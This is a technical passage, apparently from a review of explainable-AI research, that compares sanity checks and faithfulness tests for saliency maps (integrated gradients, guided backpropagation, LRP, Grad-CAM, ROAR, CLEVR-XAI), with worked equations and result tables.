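The dispute about signs began before the main study by Adebayo and colleagues came out. A workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random networks gave explanations much like those of trained ones. In a short reply, *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, traced this result to two choices in the analysis, one of which was to take the absolute value of every score before comparing the maps.

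Suppose a trained network gives four pixels the scores (3, −2, 1, −0.5) and a randomised network gives them (−3, 2, −1, 0.5). Every pixel that supported the class now counts against it, and the correlation between the maps is −1. If the signs are dropped, both maps are (3, 2, 1, 0.5) and the correlation is 1. Random weights rarely reverse every sign. If the magnitudes stay the same and each sign is as likely to flip as to stay, the signed correlation is zero on average, but the unsigned correlation is still 1.

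The other choice was to include pixels that could not change. Integrated gradients give a score of zero to any pixel that has the same value in the picture and the baseline. With a black baseline, that covers nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image, whatever the weights are. Without signs, these zeros share the lowest rank in both maps. If a fraction $p$ of the pixels are zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated, the expected rank correlation is about

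$$\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}.$$

The calculated correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect by simulation, with a correlation above 0.8 when half the entries were zero.

Sundararajan and Taly then repeated the cascade on 50 MNIST images. When the maps kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to 0.0. When signs were ignored and black pixels left out, it dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, then levelled off near 0.4. To interpret that number, they multiplied each image by two random vectors and compared the products. The average correlation was 0.424, so the image alone could account for the remaining similarity.

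They made similar points about how maps are displayed. When they showed positive and negative scores separately, parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as the weights became random, and whole strokes broke into fragments. The scores also shrank, and their sum, which equals the change in output from the baseline to the input image, approached zero. Rescaling each map for display hid this shrinkage. The shrinkage probably also depended on the random weights being small, since larger weights would produce larger outputs.

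Sundararajan and Taly tested one method on MNIST. They claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown the method to be untrustworthy, not that they had shown it to be trustworthy. The main study by Adebayo and colleagues then reported rank correlations both with and without the signs of the map's values.

Whether to use a signed or unsigned comparison depends on what the user sees. If a developer's software draws unsigned heatmaps, the unsigned comparison is relevant, and a signed correlation of zero does not help. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that some scores in the main study separated maps that looked very similar. A signed score can also exaggerate a change, as when the positive-only map reverses every sign but still marks the same pixels.

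### Why noise gets a good score

Keeping the signs does not solve the problem of noise. Binder and colleagues showed this first for SSIM, which compares two maps $A$ and $B$ one small window at a time:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{C_1+2\bar A\bar B}{C_1+\bar A^2+\bar B^2}\cdot\frac{C_2+2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}.$$

Here $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the average scores in the window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, and $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, which is positive when the two maps rise and fall together. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero.

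The first factor is never larger than 1 in absolute value, because $2|\bar A\bar B|$ is at most $\bar A^2+\bar B^2$. If the maps are unrelated, their expected covariance is zero, and the second factor becomes a small constant divided by the variances plus that constant. So

$$|\mathrm{SSIM}|\le\frac{C_2}{C_2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}.$$

For scores between 0 and 1, $C_2$ is commonly set to 0.0009. If both variances are 0.01, the bound is 0.0009/0.0209, or about 0.043. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and variances, no map with a non-negative covariance can do better in the test than one with zero covariance. Real noise has zero covariance only on average. In a 7 by 7 pixel window, the correlation between two noise patterns typically differs from zero by about 0.14, but these deviations largely cancel over a whole picture.

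The bound is low only if the scores vary enough within each window. Suppose a single pixel scores ten times as high as any other, and software rescales the map by its maximum. The variance among the other pixels falls by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the bound rises from 0.043 to 0.82. Two unrelated maps can then have a high SSIM. Binder and colleagues object to rescaling by the maximum because it depends heavily on extreme values. They instead divide each map by the square root of its average squared score, so a score of zero still means no contribution.

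Noisy maps also do well on other scores. The rank correlation between unrelated maps is zero on average. After Binder and colleagues' rescaling, the mean squared difference between two maps is 2 minus twice their average product, so unrelated maps with a mean of zero differ by 2. In their experiments, the differences for the gradient map and integrated gradients were close to 2.

In deep ReLU networks, the gradient's values vary so erratically that they resemble noise, which makes the gradient seem more sensitive to the weights. Gradient times input inherits this noise, as do integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to a lesser degree. Suppose that one method's map combines a pattern that randomisation leaves unchanged with noise that differs for each network and has nine times the pattern's variance. The correlation between its maps before and after randomisation is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. A method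 that shows the same pattern without noise gets a correlation of 1. The first method seems far more sensitive to the weights, although the pattern in its map is just as insensitive.

Gradient noise depends on the weights, and the same network and picture always give the same gradient. Low similarity between the maps before and after the weights change is therefore evidence that the gradient map responds to the weights, but it can't show whether the part that changed was informative.

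### Three scores for the same maps

*Hidden Monotonicity* used the three kinds of score that Wang and colleagues list for the original test to compare each map before and after randomisation: rank correlation (here with signs), SSIM, and HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), which compares edge directions. Lower values mean a larger change. The table includes SplitCAM, which splits the model into two networks without negative weights, as SplitLRP does, but combines activations with gradients, as Grad-CAM does.

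| Map | Edge directions | Rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitLRP, at an early layer | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| SplitCAM, one version | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.202 |

DeconvNet's map hardly changed when measured by rank correlation or edge directions, while the integrated gradients map changed a great deal. DeconvNet's map changed more than the integrated gradients map when measured by SSIM. The gradient map changed more than the integrated gradients map by edge directions and SSIM, but less by rank correlation.

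A change in contrast could produce the numbers for DeconvNet and SplitLRP. If randomisation divides every score by four, the ranking stays the same, but in a window where the scores average zero, SSIM falls to about $2(\tfrac14)/(1+\tfrac1{16})$, or 0.47, if the constants are negligible. A viewer would see the same pattern but fainter, and rescaling for display could remove that difference. For integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, part of the high SSIM may come from windows where both maps are nearly flat, since SSIM is high there even for unrelated scores.

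The conclusion of *Hidden Monotonicity* depends on which score is used. The paper reports that SplitCAM and a related method, SplitGrad, had much lower similarities than all the older methods, particularly in rank correlation and SSIM. Every version of the two methods did score below every older method in SSIM. But their rank correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.73, while integrated gradients scored 0.10 and gradient times input 0.08. When maps were compared by edge directions, those from nearly all versions of the two methods changed less than those from every older method except DeconvNet.

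The measured similarity between two maps can depend on the type of correlation used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compared maps from an image classifier before and after randomising its layers. Ignoring signs, it found more similarity with Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, than with rank correlation, which compares their order. A few very high scores in the same places could explain the difference, because they can dominate a Pearson correlation but have little effect on a rank correlation. The paper takes the low similarity as evidence that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test cannot establish this, since unrelated noise would also give a low similarity.

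### Averaging the maps first

Hedström and colleagues proposed two revised tests, first in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), and then with further experiments in "A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps". The smooth version tries to remove noise before the comparison:

1. Make $N$ copies of the picture and add different random noise to each.
2. Compute the trained network's map for every copy, and average the maps.
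3. Do the same with the randomised network.
4. Compare the two averages, for example with SSIM.

In the example with nine parts noise to one part pattern, averaging 50 maps would reduce the noise variance from 9 to 0.18 if the noise were independent between copies. The correlation would then rise from 0.1 to 1/1.18, or about 0.85, showing that the pattern had survived randomisation. If the maps had no pattern in common, the correlation would stay at zero after averaging.

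Hedström and colleagues tried the smooth test on seven methods with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, randomising from the bottom up. With 50 copies, SSIM rose sharply for the gradient and SmoothGrad but barely for guided backpropagation and the positive-only rule. This supports the claim that noise had made the gradient methods look better. However, the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Results changed little with more than 50 copies, so adding more would probably not have closed the gap.

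The smooth test also changes what is being tested. SmoothGrad averages gradients in the same way, so applying the smooth test to the gradient is close to applying the original test to SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness is arguably a property of a method, and that removing it could misrepresent the maps people use.

### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

The efficient version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into $B$ bins, finds the fraction $p_i$ of scores in each bin, and computes the entropy,

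$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i,$$

which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after full randomisation:

$$\frac{H_{\text{random}}-H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{trained}}}.$$

Suppose a map has eight pixels and four bins. For the trained network, six scores fall into one bin and two into another, so the entropy is 0.56. For the random network, each bin holds two scores, and the entropy is 1.39. The relative rise is 1.47. Hedström and colleagues expect entropy to rise for a faithful method because the random network's output is less informative. A program that returned new noise each time would produce maps with about the same entropy for both networks, so it would score near zero rather than near the top.

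They compared ten methods and a random map in four settings: the two ImageNet networks, and LeNet, a small network, trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST. The rankings differed considerably between the original test and the efficient one, and no method did best in every setting. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found the opposite. The random map also scored lower than in the original test, although Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or the basic LRP rule ranked slightly below it in some settings.

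The new position of guided backpropagation is poor evidence about its main weakness, because that weakness concerns the last layers and the efficient test randomises the whole network. The gradient may also have moved down because a map that already resembles noise cannot become much more complex.

A more basic problem is that entropy ignores where the scores are. If the map for a trained network highlights a zebra and the map for a random network highlights an elephant with the same set of scores, the relative rise in entropy is zero, although the map has changed completely. Conversely, adding noise to a fixed outline can raise the entropy while the outline stays visible.

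Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each test was. A reliable test should give stable scores and rankings after slight disturbances to the pictures or the network, and different ones after severe disturbances. They rated this from 0 to 1 for four groups of methods in each of the four settings. Each new test scored higher than the original in 12 of the 16 cases, and one of the two new tests scored highest in every case. But all the ratings were between 0.52 and 0.74, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. A reliable test may also fail to measure faithfulness, because it might rank methods consistently by the wrong property.

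### Making the map itself pass

In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) kept the existing test but changed how the map is computed. They observed that gradient times input shows the same digit whichever class it explains. For an image of a 3, the digit was clearly visible in the maps for 5 and 7 too. Their remedy, competitive gradient times input, computes a map for every class and compares the maps at each pixel. It keeps a positive score for the explained class only if no other class gives that pixel a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. It sets all other pixels to zero.

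The comparison makes sense because, in a ReLU network without biases, the scores for each class add up to that class's output. Each score is then a pixel's contribution to a class, in the same units for every class. Gupta and Arora found that the sums were roughly proportional to the outputs for one picture on VGG-19, which has biases.

The table shows the rule for three pixels of a photograph that a network classifies as a zebra.

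| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 4 | 3 | −1 | 6 |
| Horse | 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Elephant | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Competitive map for "zebra" | 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

With random weights, every class is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel. Gupta and Arora put the chance that their rule keeps a pixel for the explained class at $1/k$ for $k$ classes. The rule also keeps the lowest negative scores, so the chance is closer to $2/k$ when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, it would keep about 300 of the 150,000 colour values in a standard photograph. In their experiments on VGG-19, the map became almost blank when they randomised any layer, as predicted.

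They offer two reasons why competition does not also blank the map of a trained network. The predicted class usually has a much larger output than the others, often two to four times as large, so its pixel scores tend to be larger too. In their simulations of two competing classes, a substantial part of the original total survived. They also suggest that each class concentrates its scores on a small part of the picture. If that part is a fifth of the pixels, two classes compete on only 4% of them. This second argument is weaker for ImageNet, because if the pixels for each of 1,000 classes were independent, about 200 other classes would compete for each pixel that the predicted class relies on.

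The blank map is an improvement for developers, who could now see that something was wrong with a randomised network. But gradient times input already depended on the weights, as its signed correlation of zero shows. Competition makes that dependence visible by deleting most of the map when the classes' scores are unrelated. It would also produce a blank map if the picture were multiplied by a separate set of random numbers for each class.

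The competitive map also differs from the original in showing only which pixels favour "zebra" over every other class, so it can omit evidence that the network used. Pixel 2 in the table contributed half of the zebra score, but the map omits it because the pixel contributed slightly more to "horse". The remaining scores add up to 3 instead of 6.

A method could even pass the randomisation test with no information about how individual pixels affect the network. For example, a program could display an edge detector's output when the network is confident in its top class, and a blank map when it is not. Randomising the weights would usually remove that confidence, so the map would go blank. But when a trained network confidently recognised a zebra, the program would outline the elephant beside it and the trees behind them as well as the zebra.

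## Whether weight-sensitive maps do better in other tests of faithfulness

Sensitivity to the weights does not seem to be a good sign of faithfulness, because the maps that do better under weight randomisation do not, on the whole, do better in tests that leave the trained network unchanged. The gradient map and Grad-CAM do better than guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and the positive-only rule when the weights are randomised. In the other tests, guided backpropagation and LRP usually beat the gradient map, while Grad-CAM ranks near the top in some and at the bottom in another.

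### Blurring the highest-scored regions

Binder and colleagues ran an occlusion test on the first 1,000 validation images of ImageNet with three trained classifiers, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For each map, they did the following:

1. Make a blurred copy of the photograph.
2. Find the 30 regions with the highest average scores.
3. Replace these regions, one after another, with the same regions from the blurred copy.
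4. Record how far the predicted probability falls.

The regions were 8 or 15 pixels wide, so even the larger ones covered at most about 13% of a standard photograph. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the probability substantially more than the gradient map, gradient times input and integrated gradients did. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one under weight randomisation.

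The result is good evidence that guided backpropagation and LRP find details the network needs. It is weaker evidence that they show how the network uses those details, because a map that matches the features the lower layers detect could score well without reflecting the upper layers. Blurring also favours maps of edges. It hardly changes a smooth patch of sky, so a map that ranks the sky highly gets no credit, even if the network relies on the sky's colour.

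*Playing the network backward* reports both kinds of test for the same methods. On ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gave the most stable maps in the comparison, with a rank correlation to the originals of 0.454 even after full randomisation. The table shows how this rule and four others did on 565 ImageNet photographs. The removal score is the area under the curve of the network's output as the first 20% of pixels are removed, starting with the highest-scored.

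| Map on ViT-B/16 | Removal score (lower is better) | Share of scores on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.08 | 0.41 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 | 0.52 |
| αβ-rule | 6.97 | 0.51 |
| αβ-rule, sharpened to locate objects | 7.48 | 0.71 |
| AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers | 6.43 | 0.64 |

The most stable map did much better than the gradient and about as well as SmoothGrad. The sharpened version of the αβ-rule was slightly more sensitive to the weights than the original but did worse in the removal test. On VGG-16, the stabilised basic rule kept a rank correlation of 0.341 after full randomisation and did best in the removal test. These results don't show that stability makes a map faithful, because the methods also differ in how noisy they are, and noise both lowers similarity after randomisation and scatters the pixels that the test removes.

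### Unnatural pictures

A partly blurred or blanked picture is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network's output may fall because the picture looks strange and not because information is missing. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches in four ways. Three filled the patch with black, white or the scan's minimum intensity. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the transformer's computation.

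The table gives the area under the confidence curve as patches are removed in the order of each map's scores, and smaller areas are better. Gradient attention rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across layers with gradients. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, multiplies activations by gradients at each position instead of averaging the gradients first.

| Order of removal | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
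|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no map was clearly better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, all three maps were far better than a random order. The network and the maps were the same in both tests, so a researcher who used only black patches would have wrongly concluded that the maps were useless. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation to how strange the altered scans were. Their network was right on only 57% of the 116 test samples, which limits how far the ranking of methods carries over to other networks, but the choice of replacement had a large effect.

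Binder and colleagues chose blurring to keep the photograph's colours and avoid harsh artefacts, but they concede that occlusion is an imperfect criterion and that other ways of altering the picture would give different measurements.

### Removal with retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to solve this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by retraining the network on the altered pictures. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the pixels that a map scores highest with the average colour in every training and test picture. They then train a new network on the altered training set, and a map rates better if accuracy falls further.

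An artificial example shows why they thought retraining was necessary. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and ranked those four last, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. Photographs gave a similar result. After random removal of 90% of the pixels, a ResNet-50 not trained on such images had an accuracy of 0.5%, while a retrained one reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact photographs.

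They used ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes), and trained five networks on each altered dataset. The table gives the accuracy in percent after removing 10% or 90% of the pixels. Lower accuracy is a better result for the map.

| Order of removal | ImageNet, 10% | ImageNet, 90% | Birdsnap, 10% | Birdsnap, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 63.5 | 60.1 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 72.9 | 65.9 | 59.7 | 44.3 |
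| Gradient | 72.9 | 66.8 | 62.1 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 68.2 | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.3 | 70.4 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 69.4 | 11.1 | 42.9 | 12.4 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation are no better than a random order. Nearly all their results support this, although guided backpropagation was slightly better than random on all three datasets when 10% of the pixels were removed. ROAR is therefore evidence against maps on both sides of the dispute, but it is weaker evidence against guided backpropagation, which beat integrated gradients in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and removal level and the gradient in 11. Some of the differences on ImageNet are below one percentage point, while those on Food 101 are mostly larger. The gradient beat guided backpropagation most clearly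 when 90% of the pixels were removed, far more than Binder and colleagues covered in their occlusion test.

Much of the poor performance may come from how the test treats signs. It removes the pixels with the highest signed scores first, so those with large negative scores are removed last. A guided map can contain negative scores, as it did in the small network, and these may fall on the object just as the positive ones do. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking them, all three methods became slightly better than random, and guided backpropagation improved by 8.4% at the 90% level.

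Squaring and averaging the gradients had a much larger effect. Squared SmoothGrad squares the gradients for 15 noisy copies of a picture and averages the squares. Removing pixels according to the resulting maps took out whole objects instead of scattered pixels. The same treatment improved guided backpropagation just as much, to 15.5% on ImageNet and 5.2% on Birdsnap at the 90% level, and on Birdsnap it beat the gradient version. How the scores were combined therefore mattered far more than whether the underlying map was sensitive to the last layers.

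Retraining also creates a new problem. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map outlines a bird and the test blanks out those pixels, the blank area still has the bird's shape. This may be why accuracy in the guided backpropagation test on Birdsnap rose from 55.5% with half the pixels removed to 59.8% with 90% removed. The surviving negative scores could also explain the rise.

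The new networks may also use different evidence from the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR indicates which features matter in a dataset more than which features one network uses. Suppose a network recognises a species only by its beak, and a faithful map marks the beak. A network retrained on images with the beaks removed could learn to use the wings instead, and the faithful map would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, which is why they tested several removal levels.

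Grad-CAM, which they did not include, does well in this test. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels chosen by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM was among the methods that found important pixels. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Grad-CAM did much better on CIFAR-10, and that integrated gradients did poorly despite the axioms it satisfies. These results favour a weight-sensitive map, but Grad-CAM may do well because its maps are smooth. Once smoothed, the maps from the 2021 paper's own method performed about as well as Grad-CAM's.

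### Pictures with one relevant object among several

Arras and colleagues tested maps without altering the picture or the network. They used computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, and a network that answers questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only the sphere is relevant to that question, so they could measure how much of a map's total score fell on it. Their test set, CLEVR-XAI, has 39,761 simple questions with a single target object and 100,000 more complex ones. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

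The table gives the average share of the scores that fell on the target, on any object, and on the target when it covered at least 1,000 pixels.

| Map | Target | Any object | Large targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best version | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Positive-only rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
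| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The best version of LRP used the positive-only rule in all the hidden layers and a special rule for pixels in the first layer, so the two highest-ranked maps both had poor randomisation results. The basic rule, which does respond to later weights, gave very poor maps when used in every layer. DeconvNet, which fails most randomisation tests, and Grad-CAM, which usually passes them, both ranked near the bottom. The ranking was much the same for the complex questions.

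Guided backpropagation's lead over the gradient is less certain. For large targets, the gradient had a larger share of its total score on the object (0.82 against 0.76), but guided backpropagation had a larger fraction of its highest-scored pixels there (0.63 against 0.55). The gradient's share can be high because a few of its pixels have very large scores.

Arras and colleagues used the known targets to choose the best settings for each method, and some methods scored well only with the right settings. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with a black one. A developer with an ordinary classifier would not have known targets for choosing these settings.

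The test also assumes that the network relies on the target. To check this, Arras and colleagues repeated it with questions about colour alone, which the network can answer only from the target. LRP scored 0.87 and guided backpropagation 0.64, and the ranking hardly changed.

These results seem to conflict with Sixt and colleagues' finding that the positive-only rule and guided backpropagation lose information from later layers. In this network, the question enters after the convolutional layers, so the convolutional features and ReLU masks are the same for every question about a scene. A map that depended only on those layers could not shift from one object to another when the target changed. These maps do shift, so they must carry information from later layers.

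Arras and colleagues suggest that the loss may become serious only in networks much deeper than their 12-layer network. Depth is probably not the whole explanation, because Sixt and colleagues measured almost complete convergence in a six-layer network. A better explanation is that, in convolutional layers, they measured only how relevance divides among the channels at each position, not how much relevance reaches that position. If the upper layers send most of the relevance to the sphere's position, the map will mark the sphere, even if it shows nothing about which of the sphere's features led to the answer.

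CLEVR-XAI measures only location, so it can't detect a loss of that kind. Arras and colleagues also explained only the predicted answer. A map for a wrong answer, such as "rubber" for a metal sphere, might have looked the same.

### Planted faults

Another way to know what a map should show is to build a fault into the network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs, using pictures with all the birds in front of sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of pictures correctly when they showed only the background, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

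All the methods they tested gave some weight to the background, and the gradient and guided backpropagation did about equally well. The SSIM between each map and a mask that covered the background but not the animal was 0.62 for the gradient and 0.58 for guided backpropagation. When they weighted the mask by each method's own map of the empty background, the scores were 0.83 and 0.82. An edge detector would probably do well in this second comparison too, because it marks the same background edges whether or not an animal stands in front of them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the maps depended on what the network had learned.

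Neither weight-sensitive maps nor the others revealed mislabelled training pictures. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, then compared maps of the same picture from two networks, one trained with its correct label and one with the wrong label. The maps were similar for every method, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. Some of that similarity may be correct, because the network may not have learned all the wrong labels. Its accuracy on its training pictures was 93.2%, and if that figure counts the flipped labels as the correct answers, the network may have learned as few as a third of them.

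A third fault separated the methods more clearly. Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothes to a network trained on handwritten digits, and compared its maps with those from a network trained on clothes. The rank correlation was 0.51 for guided backpropagation and almost exactly zero for the gradient. With a network trained on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.25 and about zero. A developer who had loaded the wrong network would therefore see a familiar pattern in the guided backpropagation map. Noise would also give a correlation of zero, and the gradient maps still had an SSIM of 0.70 and 0.57 in the two cases, so the error might not be visible in them either.

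They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the company should sell the product. Median ratings with the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for the sound network, and 2, 2 and 3 for the network that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the maps for the network that relied on backgrounds highlighted the wrong area, but some recommended it anyway. The testers firmly rejected a network with a random top layer, mostly because its predictions were wrong and seldom because of the maps, so the gradient map's sensitivity to the last layer was of little practical use for detecting this fault.

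### Weights that do not affect the prediction

A map can also respond to weights that make no difference to the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the softmax function, with which classifiers turn class scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. The number can be any function $g(x)$ of the picture. The scores $S_i(x)+g(x)$ then give the same probabilities as $S_i(x)$, but the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of $g$.

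Suppose a network with two classes gives a photograph a score of 3 for "zebra" and 1 for "horse". The probability of "zebra" is 0.88. Someone then changes the network to add five times the brightness of one corner pixel to both scores. The difference between the scores is still 2, so the probability is still 0.88, and the probabilities for every other photograph are also unchanged. But the gradient of the "zebra" score at the corner pixel has increased by 5, which may make that pixel the brightest point in the gradient map.

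The gradient map correctly describes the "zebra" score, but it would mislead a user who wants to know why the network prefers "zebra" to "horse". Explaining the logarithm of the probability instead of the score removes this problem, because the added function cancels. Guided backpropagation would usually mark the corner pixel too, since the added signal is positive, so the example does not support maps that ignore later weights. It does show that changing the weights can change a map in ways that are irrelevant to the prediction.

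Ordinary training doesn't deliberately add such a function, and gradient maps of trained networks often have a sensible structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this structure comes from an implicit model of what each class looks like, rather than from the network's ability to tell classes apart. A class score can be read as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density, which measures how typical a picture is of its class. The gradient then shows how to make the picture more typical. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra objective that brought this implied density closer to the real distribution of pictures. The gradient maps became more structured and did better as explanations, although classification accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Making the implied density less accurate made the maps less structured and worse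 as explanations.

The same reasoning applies to removal tests. If a researcher measures the fall in the class score, an added function $g$ can change the result without changing any prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy, and Binder and colleagues measured probabilities. The removal scores in *Playing the network backward* are so large that they appear to be based on raw class scores, so its comparison is more open to this objection.

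### What integrated gradients can miss

Integrated gradients respond to the weights when maps are compared with their signs kept, but they can mislead a user about how a small change in one feature would affect the network's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help.

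Two functions of a single feature show the difficulty:

$$f_1(x)=x,\qquad f_2(x)=3x-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ are 0 at $x=0$ and 2 at $x=2$. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients must give the feature a score of 2 for both functions, because completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output. But at $x=2$, a small increase in the feature raises $f_1$ and lowers $f_2$. The gradient is 1 for $f_1$ and −1 for $f_2$, so it gives the correct answer to the applicant's question in both cases.

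The theorem covers every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the possible models include many piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks do, and that the baseline lies outside the small range of changes the user cares about.

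Bilodeau and colleagues judge a user's conclusions by two worst-case rates: the chance of correctly accepting a hypothesis about the model when it is true, and the chance of correctly rejecting it when a rival hypothesis is true. Flipping a coin gives rates that add up to 1. According to the theorem, no way of reading a complete and linear map can guarantee a sum above 1.

This result concerns the worst case, so integrated gradients can still be informative for many actual networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analysed averages over random polynomial models and ran experiments on eight tabular and image datasets, and found that the methods could fail there too. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly, for example by changing the credit score and watching the output. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies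 even to very simple functions when they depend on a group of correlated features, and proposes scoring such features as a group.

The gradient is reliable only for very small changes, so the theorem doesn't make it a better explanation in general. In the earlier example of a function that rises and then stays flat, the gradient gave the feature no credit. Integrated gradients would therefore score better than the gradient on an occlusion test, although the gradient would score well on a test that uses small changes. Some disagreements between tests arise because the tests use changes of different sizes, and more careful measurement would not remove them.

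### Object size and the number of classes in a picture

Grad-CAM's uneven record has a different cause. It was one of the two best methods on the breast scans and did well with retraining on CIFAR-10, but it came last on CLEVR-XAI. Its coarse map marks large connected areas, which helps in a removal test because removing scattered pixels leaves redundant detail nearby, but hurts when the target is a small object. For large targets, the share of Grad-CAM's highest-scored pixels that lay on the object rose from 0.17 to 0.55. Arras and colleagues also blame averaging gradients over positions, which dilutes information about location.

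Single-object photographs hide the main weakness of maps that ignore later weights, both in occlusion tests and when people inspect the maps. Arras and colleagues argue that similar maps for different classes should be expected from a network trained on such photographs, because it detects all the important features in a picture whatever the class and separates the classes only in its final layer. On this view, critics have somewhat overstated the need for maps to distinguish classes, at least for networks trained to give each picture one label.

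The breast MRI study tests more directly whether information about the class helps. Poolpol and colleagues computed several maps in two versions, one for the class being explained and one averaged over all three classes. With attention masking, averaging over the classes raised the area under the deletion curve from 0.336 to 0.475 for Grad-CAM and from 0.336 to 0.409 for gradient attention rollout. A random order gave 0.512. For a third method, the two versions scored almost the same.

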